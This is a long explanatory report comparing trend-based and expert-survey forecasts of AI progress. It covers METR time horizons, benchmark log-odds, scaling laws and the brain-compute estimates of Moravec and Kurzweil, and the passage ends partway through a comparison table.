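# Early forecasts of AI progress: why they were dismissed, how they turned out, and how trend extrapolation compares with expert consensus

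## What are a trend-based forecast and an expert consensus?

People have predicted when artificial intelligence (AI) would reach certain abilities for about as long as the field has existed. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and the mathematician Irving John Good expected an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki list of such predictions, records both. Neither prediction came true. From the late 1980s a few forecasters used a different method. They plotted changes in something measurable, such as the computing power that a dollar buys, and extended the line until it reached a level at which they expected machines to match people. Many specialists thought this was naive. Whether these forecasters or the specialists came closer to the truth depends a good deal on what counts as an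 expert, a forecast and a success.

Four forecasters recur in this report. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec published a forecast for human-level machines. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, extrapolated trends in computing power decades ahead in a 2001 essay and several books. Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher, gave dates for human-level AI on a personal blog before co-founding DeepMind. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, works at the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios with specific dates and revises them every few months.

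Some of what these people wrote about has since happened. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis and proofs separating major classes in algebraic complexity theory, though human researchers still set the agenda. In software, the research organisation METR tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the test suite has too few tasks that long.

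### The basic terms

To make a trend-based forecast, a forecaster measures how a quantity has changed over time and assumes that the pattern will continue. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) describes this as extrapolating established patterns in a time series, which is a set of observations taken at regular intervals. For example, a parent might mark a child's height on the door frame every birthday, find that the marks are about six centimetres apart, and buy next year's coat for a child six centimetres taller. The parent doesn't need a theory of growth, but the method fails once the child stops growing, and the marks give little warning of when that will happen.

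A judgement forecast is based on what a person knows and thinks likely, not on a rule that turns past data into a number. Often there is no alternative, as when a new medicine has no sales history. OTexts' *4.2 Key principles*, part of an online forecasting textbook, describes how forecasters of public spending on medicines use judgement for newly listed drugs and the effects of new policies, and data for the rest. People who forecast by judgement are known to stay too close to the first number they hear, give recent events too much weight and see patterns in noise.

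An expert consensus is the middle of a group of specialists' forecasts, usually the median, which has half the forecasts below it and half above. A homeowner uses one when she asks five builders how long a new kitchen will take and plans around the middle estimate. If the longest estimate were two years instead of six months, the median would stay the same.

In AI, an expert consensus usually comes from a survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. The term means, roughly, unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a similar survey one year earlier, the corresponding year was 2060.

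The word "consensus" suggests more agreement than a median contains. Some respondents in the 2023 survey expected such machines within a few years and others in hundreds of years. In a separate expert survey in 2025, Sarma and colleagues report, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. (These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them.)

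An expert consensus also depends on which experts are asked. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares forecasts from five groups with some claim to expertise on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human cognitive work. As of January 2025, leaders of AI companies gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2026. In 2022, a panel of superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2047. The groups answered at different times and with different definitions of AGI in mind, so the gap overstates their disagreement.

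A superforecaster earns the name through accuracy in a forecasting tournament. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, had competing teams give probabilities on hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers online, and each year its organisers named the most accurate 2% superforecasters. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that about 70% of them kept that status the next year, which is hard to explain by luck. But the questions were about events between a month and a year ahead, and Kokotajlo notes that political events are much harder to foresee at five or ten years. A superforecaster's date for AGI is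 therefore a judgement forecast from someone with an excellent record on shorter-term and more ordinary questions.

### Why the categories mix

Few forecasts are purely trend-based or purely expert consensus. In business, according to *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, the usual practice is to produce a statistical forecast and then adjust it by judgement. *Forecasting*, an encyclopedic review of the field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), has a section on such adjustments. OTexts' *4.7 Judgmental adjustments* describes an example from Australian tourism. A unit at the national tourism agency first runs statistical models. A technical committee of researchers and economists then adjusts the results by consensus, and a second committee, with members from government and industry, adjusts them again. The published figures for domestic tourism proved too optimistic. The textbook's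 own proposal had been to forecast from models alone, and it suggests that the meetings may have caused the optimism. But the published figures came from both the models and the committees, so they can't be classed as simply a trend-based forecast or an expert consensus.

AI forecasts mix the two methods in the same way. A researcher answering a survey can first extrapolate from recent results, and the Good Judgment Project's training encouraged volunteers to make cautious use of time series and historical data. Forecasters who extrapolate trends also have to use judgement. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario for the development of superhuman AI, lists trend extrapolation, wargames and expert feedback among its inputs.

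Trend-based forecasts still require judgment about which trend to extend and how steep it is. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) re-estimated how fast METR's time horizon was doubling. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both previously used a median of 5.5 months. Given the same data, Kokotajlo now chose 4 months and Lifland 4.5. By August the same team preferred a different trend, the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers at AI companies, though no measurement determined which of the two trends to extend.

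So trend-based forecasts and expert consensus differ in degree. The practical test is whether an outsider could get the same number from the data and the stated rule. This is easy for the child's height. An outsider can also recompute a survey's median from the experts' answers, but can't recompute the answers themselves.

### A quantity and a milestone

Some forecasts are about a measured quantity, such as an AI system's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common capability scale, on which the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year. Three more years at that pace would add 1.65 units, giving a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. The paper adds that this calculation does not account for what drives the trend, and that progress might slow or AI might speed up AI research. Still, somebody can check the forecast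 in October 2028 by running the tests.

AGI is a milestone that people have to recognise when it comes, and they do not agree on what it would look like. Sarma and colleagues list definitions that range from doing most economically valuable work to automating nearly all AI research. A system scoring 4.4 might satisfy one of these definitions, or none. To get from the score to the milestone, a forecaster has to add a linking assumption that the measurements do not contain, namely that a system that reaches a certain level will also be able to do what the definition requires.

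A little algebra shows where it enters. Suppose a quantity stands at *Q*₀ today and doubles every *d* months, and suppose the milestone arrives when the quantity reaches *Q*\*. Then

waiting time = *d* × log₂(*Q*\* / *Q*₀).

The data supply *Q*₀ and, with some argument, *d*. They do not supply *Q*\*.

Kokotajlo's spring update shows how much a forecast can depend on that last number. Its milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo had assumed that this required a time horizon of three years at an 80% success rate, but lowered the requirement to one year after seeing what the model Claude Opus 4.6 could do. On a plain exponential that doubles every four months, dividing *Q*\* by three brings the date forward by 4 × log₂3 months, or a little over six months.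 Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in that update, partly for this reason and partly because of new data and the faster doubling time. In August, the team conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

There are good reasons for that doubt. When the best systems could do roughly hour-long tasks half the time, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, asked why they had not taken over more everyday work. For example, people were still writing emails, most of which take less than an hour. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. First, METR timed people who were new to each task, and they are slower than a professional who knows the project. Second, the tasks are mostly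 in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Third, the tasks are tidy and a program can check whether they were done correctly, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. METR (2026) also reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on vision than for software and research tasks.

Some forecasters start a step earlier, extending the growth of training compute (the amount of computation that goes into building a model) and inferring capability from it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found that only seven of the 62 AI systems in its sample had both a public compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Seven systems are weak evidence for a link between compute and time horizon, and weaker evidence for a link between either measure and AGI.

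Forecasters who see the same charts can reach very different conclusions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation that Patel (2026) published on 27 November, Kokotajlo gave a better than even chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil gave this about a 20% chance.

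### Three senses of "vindicated"

A forecast can be right about an event but wrong about its timing and cause. For example, a forecaster might have predicted in 1990 that a machine would perform some feat by 2010 because computers would be fast enough by then. If a machine performed it in 2016, thanks largely to a new training method, the forecaster was right about the event, wrong about the date, and wholly or mostly wrong about the reason. People who argue over old AI forecasts are often judging different parts of the prediction, so it helps to assess the event, the timing and the reason separately.

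To judge a forecast, we need to know exactly which event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, since a capability can exist in a laboratory for years before it changes the economy. A forecast also needs a date, because without one, a prediction that something will happen can never be proved wrong.

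Many AI forecasts have been wrong about timing. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on the AI 2027 scenario’s quantitative measures was also slower than predicted, at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. Whether that counts as correct depends on the margin of error allowed, which should be set before the result is known.

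The reasoning behind a forecast matters because it affects how much to trust the forecaster's next one. Someone can name the right year because two mistakes cancel out, for example if hardware improves more slowly than they expected and software improves faster. That gives no special reason to believe their forecast for the following decade. A forecaster can also be right about the causes of progress but wrong about the numbers. In March 2025 Todd argued that four drivers of progress, including larger training runs and software that lets models act as agents, would keep working through 2028. So far they have, but Todd's numbers for the end of 2026 were too low. Telling skill from luck requires many forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

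The same distinctions apply to the critics. In 2016, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*, Bill Gates said that human-level AI would take "at least 5 times as long" as Kurzweil claimed. Gates disputed only the timing, so he could be right even if the machines Kurzweil predicted do arrive.

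## How is a forecast made from a trend?

Gates and Kurzweil's disagreement about timing was in effect about how fast machines were catching up with people. A trend-based forecast expresses that speed as a number. The forecaster chooses a quantity and a period over which to measure it, finds a scale on which the measurements lie close to a straight line, and fits the line. The forecaster then extends the line to a later date, estimates how far off the result could be, and explains what it would mean in practice.

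Many quantities in computing grow by a fairly steady percentage each year, as money does in a savings account. The formula for this exponential growth is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

where x₀ is the value at the start, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time in the same units as t. At 6% interest, savings double in about 12 years. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/d

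which is a straight line with slope 1/d. That is why forecasters plot exponential growth on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same height.

If the starting value x₀ is set at twice its true value, every predicted date comes one doubling time too early, however far ahead the forecast reaches. An error in the doubling time d has a larger effect on longer forecasts. After one year, a quantity that doubles every seven months has grown by a factor of 3.3, and one that doubles every four months by a factor of 8. After three years, the factors are 35 and 512.

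### How METR measures a time horizon

AI progress has no obvious measure like a bank balance. Every 2019 model would have scored zero on a benchmark hard enough for today's models, and a benchmark that suited the 2019 models is now too easy. METR therefore measured the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives a reason to expect this to work: AI agents seemed to fail more often because they couldn't string many steps together than because they lacked the skill for a single step.

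Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The 66 shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four files, take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, for example, takes about nine minutes. The last seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research.

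METR timed the tasks by paying professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no such timings. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

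The next step turns these results into one number per model. Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where t is the length of the task, β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%. So h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would therefore succeed about 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks, and about 20% of the time on five-hour ones.

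The results behind the smooth curve are very uneven. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. On this line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, the same figure METR had announced in March 2025. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days.

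METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method, with less robust data, to work outside software and research, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends, but at very different levels. The choice of what to measure therefore seems to affect estimates of AI's current ability more than estimates of how fast it is improving.

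### Choosing the period and the curve

The seven-month doubling time covers 2019 to early 2025. Estimates from shorter, more recent periods show faster growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-measured 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks, gives 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. By then the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information.

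| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR, enlarged task set | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, enlarged task set | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Faisal, on METR's November update | recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

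A long period contains more models, so one unusual model matters less. A short period is a better guide if the pace has changed, but that is hard to know at the time. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Todd was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last, and often chose numbers halfway between the two trends. Those forecasts turned out to be too low.

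The table also shows that the choice of tasks affects the doubling time. On the old task set, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. These revisions made the trend line steeper.

A forecaster also has to choose a curve. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date). *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes an S-curve instead. Its model separates the gains from reasoning, where an AI system works through a problem before answering, from the gains in the underlying base models. In this model, growth levels off unless there is another breakthrough of similar size. The model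 fits the past horizons more closely than METR's exponential, but it has more parameters, which makes a close fit easier to get, and the paper concedes that the comparison is not rigorous.

METR objects to S-curves because the early part of one looks just like an exponential. Until growth visibly slows, tiny differences in the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously. According to Faisal, the November update still showed no slowdown. An S-curve remains possible, but any levelling off lies further ahead. Fitting a curve to part of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest is a better test than how closely it matches past data. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), which predicts the scores of large models from those of small ones, uses low error in this kind of extrapolation as one criterion for choosing a curve.

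A logarithmic scale may not be the right measure of progress. On that scale, going from three minutes to 30 is the same advance as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this against the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks by fitting a flexible curve to the relation between the time a task takes people and its difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly harder for AI than one that takes a few minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time.

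This may explain part of the apparent speed-up. On the new task set, GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7's was an hour, so the models released between them crossed the flat stretch. Some of the growth measured in those two years could therefore be an artifact of the task set. The flat stretch can't explain the growth since then, because recent models' horizons are well past 30 minutes.

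### How uncertain is the line?

Kwa and colleagues gave their doubling time a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, which they calculated by randomly resampling their tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. The interval shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the set. It does not account for the possibility that progress speeds up or slows down, which is usually the bigger worry.

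Human timings add another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while accounting for failed human attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had finished. Counting the failures raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the timings were all off in the same direction by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

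If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the whole line moves up but its slope stays the same. With a four-month doubling time, an error of 2.3 times shifts a predicted date by about five months. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out such an error, because METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, and only METR has the data to check.

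The measurements are also least reliable for the newest models, where forecasters need them most. METR's January task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how this affects a forecast. In January, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 to allow for the faster recent pace, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after the previous leader. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. But the confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which could mean anything from hardly any progress since the previous leader to nearly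 four doublings.

### A forecast for the end of 2026

A question from the forecasting panel LEAP can serve as a worked example. LEAP regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In a round that opened on 20 April 2026, it asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The year had 255 days left, or about 8.4 months.

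With METR's original seven-month doubling:

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

With a four-month doubling, which Kokotajlo had adopted earlier that month:

1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) ≈ 6.4 hours

The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The expert and superforecaster medians were almost exactly on the slower trend, whether or not the forecasters had calculated it. Todd predicted 6 hours, which corresponds to a doubling time of 4.2 months, with a range of about 5 to 9 hours. The statistical interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, excludes the faster trend and would have given only 3.1 to 4.4 hours.

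On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was nearly the experts' figure for December.

That result also depends heavily on the starting point. The record horizon jumps when a strong new model comes out, and the April baseline came just before a large jump. Restarting the calculation on 8 May from 3.1 hours gives 6.7 hours by year-end with the seven-month doubling and about 12 with the four-month one. The slower trend now gives a higher forecast than the faster one did less than three weeks earlier. Fitting a line through many models makes the forecast less sensitive to the latest record.

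The evidence for the autumn is less direct. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour working week. If that figure is for 50% success, as METR's headline figures are, and the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, then the 80% horizon is roughly seven to ten hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a much higher 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. That number is an outside estimate, converted from models' scores on a general capability index into METR's units, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement. Both 80% figures are above the panel's medians, and the seven-to-ten-hour figure is close to what the four-month doubling predicted.

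The panel's answers to a related question are harder to reconcile with any of these trends. The median expert expected a model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. Eight hours is 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours, which would take until September 2027 at seven months per doubling and until February 2027 at four. Together, the experts' two medians imply normal growth until December 2026 and then a doubling time of at least 29 months. Many experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may have extended a trend for the near date and relied on a general impression for the distant one.

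### From the line to a milestone

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A rough check gives a similar date. Going from o3's horizon of 110 minutes to 167 hours takes 6.5 doublings, which at 207 days each would take until about the end of 2028.

A working month here means a month of work by someone new to the task. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's software as the staff who maintained it, and the AI agents did as well as one would predict from the contractors' times. A task that takes a newcomer a month might therefore take a regular employee between two days and a week.

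Naam argues that the gap is far wider. OpenAI and Google have published estimates of the length of tasks that AI completes in their own research work. By Naam's calculation, the reconstructed September horizon is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would suggest. These results are evidence against using METR's line as a direct measure of real work, though they don't show that it was wrong about METR's tasks. If the slower growth continues, multiplying by a fixed correction factor won't make the line match real work.

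### Why scores need log-odds

Unlike a time horizon, which can double indefinitely, a test score can't exceed 100%. Forecasters sometimes forget such limits. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, Epoch AI found that some respondents had predicted scores on a machine-learning benchmark above the theoretical maximum.

Extrapolating scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, soon gives impossible results. According to Epoch AI, the best score was 2.0% when the survey was written at the end of 2024, and 40.7% a year later. Another increase by the same factor, about twenty, would bring the score to 828%. Adding the same number of percentage points each year instead gives a possible 79% for the end of 2026, but an impossible 118% for the end of 2027.

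The usual remedy is to convert the score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2, 99% becomes 4.6, and scores below 50% become negative. The log-odds scale has no upper or lower limit, so a forecaster can extend a straight line on it and convert the result back into a score, which will always lie between 0% and 100%.

There is also a reason to expect a straight line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models a score as

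score = σ(α · (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger when the problems are similar in difficulty. Taking log-odds of both sides leaves α(C − D). If capability rises steadily, so do the log-odds. It is like a student who improves steadily through a course and takes the same exam every month. At first few questions are within reach, then many come within reach at about the same time, and at the end only a few very hard ones remain. The model assumes that a single number can describe capability, and the paper says openly that this is not really true.

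The following calculation was made for this report in December 2026, when the result was already known, so it illustrates the method but can't count as a success for it. It has two versions because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% at the end of 2024, and either score could serve as the starting point.

| Score at end of 2024 | Log-odds, end of 2024 | Log-odds, end of 2025 (40.7%) | Change in a year | Log-odds, end of 2026 | Score at end of 2026 |
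|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3.89 | −0.38 | +3.52 | 3.14 | 96% |
| 24% | −1.15 | −0.38 | +0.78 | 0.40 | 60% |

According to Todd, the actual score was 94% by September 2026. For the end of that month, the line from 2% gives about 90%, and the line from 24% gives about 55%.

A forecaster using log-odds in December 2025 would still have had to choose between two starting scores, one giving a forecast of 96% and the other 60%. There were decent arguments for both. The 24% score was more recent, but starting from it leaves out the jump that o3 had just made. If such jumps are a normal part of progress, a forecast should allow for more of them. More measurements from before 2025 would have helped, because with only two points, the choice of starting score determines the forecast.

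The scores also need to be comparable. Todd gives 40% for the end of 2025, which matches Epoch AI's 40.7%, so the two series probably cover the same problems up to then. The 94% may still refer to a different version of the benchmark or different levels of difficulty. If the benchmark's makers corrected faulty problems in the meantime, for example, later scores would be somewhat higher than on the original set. A small revision could easily explain the gap between 90% and 94%, but not the gap between 55% and 94%.

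Todd had formally forecast 32% for the end of 2026. This was too low, which Todd attributes partly to not appreciating that going from 2% to 4% is as big an advance as going from 10% to 20%. The two steps are about the same size in log-odds, at 0.7 and 0.8.

Log-odds can also mislead when scores are near the maximum. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88% and the result was 80.9%. Some respondents had reasoned that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, so the real ceiling may be closer to 90% than to 100%. A forecaster who knows about a lower ceiling can build it into the formula.

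### What scaling laws add

So far the only reason to expect these lines to continue is that they have continued before. For some AI trends there is a further reason. A scaling law is a smooth relation between the compute used to train a model and the model's error, which for a language model means how badly it predicts the next piece of text. A common form is

E(C) = E∞ + k · C^(−a)

Here C is the training compute, E∞ is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and k and a are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If a is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the removable part of the error by about 11%. Another tenfold increase cuts what is left of that part by about 11% again.

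Researchers find scaling laws by training a series of models that differ mainly in size and compute. This is closer to an experiment than charting past releases, because the researchers change the cause and observe the effect. So if the compute used to train new models has been growing, a scaling law helps explain why the models have improved and gives some reason to expect further improvement while that growth continues. Sarma and colleagues note that scaling laws have held with surprising consistency as compute grew by several factors of ten.

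Predicting text well is different from solving problems, so a forecaster must also relate error or compute to test scores. S-curves often work here as well. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) gives an example from HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, in which an S-curve in the logarithm of the number of training steps fits a model's accuracy with a typical error of two percentage points.

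On very hard benchmarks, small models may all score zero, which leaves no trend to fit. *Hinted Scaling Laws* gets around this by giving the models hints. With enough help, even a small model gets some answers right, so the researchers can fit one curve relating score to both compute and the amount of help. They then use the curve to predict a larger model's score without help.

Researchers fit scaling laws to existing data, so the laws may not hold at scales no one has tried. To predict a date, a forecaster also has to combine a scaling law with the trend in how much compute companies will buy, which depends on their budgets and on the supply of chips and electricity.

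## What did Moravec and Kurzweil predict, and how did it turn out?

Long before anyone had measured a scaling law, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil needed a way to get from the price of computing to what machines would be able to do. Both used the human brain as the link. Their argument has four steps:

1. We can estimate how much computing a human brain does.
2. The price of computing falls exponentially.
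3. An affordable machine will therefore match a brain's computing power by a date that we can calculate.
4. Software that makes good use of this power will arrive at about the same time.

Anyone with an estimate of the brain's computing power and the rate at which the price of computing falls can calculate when hardware that matches the brain will be affordable. That calculation doesn't guarantee that the necessary software will exist, and the more serious critics focused on the software.

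### How much computing does a brain do?

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

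Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. The special chips in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that share independently.

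Other ways of estimating the brain's computing power give very different answers. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), Anders Sandberg pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neurons instead of volume would cut the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg's own rough count of signals between groups of neurons came to 10 billion MIPS. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a ten-thousandfold difference in the brain estimate moves the predicted date by 20 years.

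Moravec's own estimate had risen from 1 trillion operations a second in 1974 to 10 trillion in the 1988 book *Mind Children* and 100 trillion in 1998, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). Colleagues found the 1974 figure horribly pessimistic. AI researchers were then using computers that did about a million operations a second, and Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought these were already fast enough and only ideas were missing.

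Moravec's dates changed too. In 1974 he thought that a programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings could build the necessary machine in about ten years. His 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, forecast human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". There was no such programme, and the machine was not built. In *Mind Children* Moravec extrapolated the price of computing instead of assuming a crash effort, and forecast 10 trillion operations a second in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. The 1998 paper forecast 100 trillion before 2030 in a home computer costing about $1,000.

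Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was higher. In *The virtual book revisited*, a magazine column first printed in February 1993, Kurzweil (2024) described a neural computer that processed 128 million connections a second and said the brain was 150 million times faster. That puts the brain at about 19,000 trillion connections a second. Kurzweil expected machines to match it by 2019, and admitted that "2020" would have sounded less falsely precise. By 2005 the estimate was 10,000 trillion for reproducing what each brain region does, and a thousand times more for simulating every neuron in detail. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, uses the lower figure and predicts that $1,000 will buy that much computing power around 2023. A Kurzweil timeline in Computerwoche, a German trade paper, gives the date as 2020.

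### What $1,000 bought

Graphics cards are among the cheapest ways to buy raw computing power, and AI models run on the same kind of chip. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599. Nvidia rates it at about 83 trillion operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic and about 660 trillion in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that many AI models can use. At that price, $1,000 bought about 52 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or about 413 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

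| Forecast | Date given | Operations a second per $1,000 | 2022 card, 32-bit | 2022 card, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 2020 or 2030 | 1 trillion | 52 times the forecast | 413 times |
| Moravec, 1998 | before 2030 | 100 trillion | half | 4 times |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2019 | 3,300 trillion | 1/64 | 1/8 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | about 2023 | 10,000 trillion | 1/190 | 1/24 |

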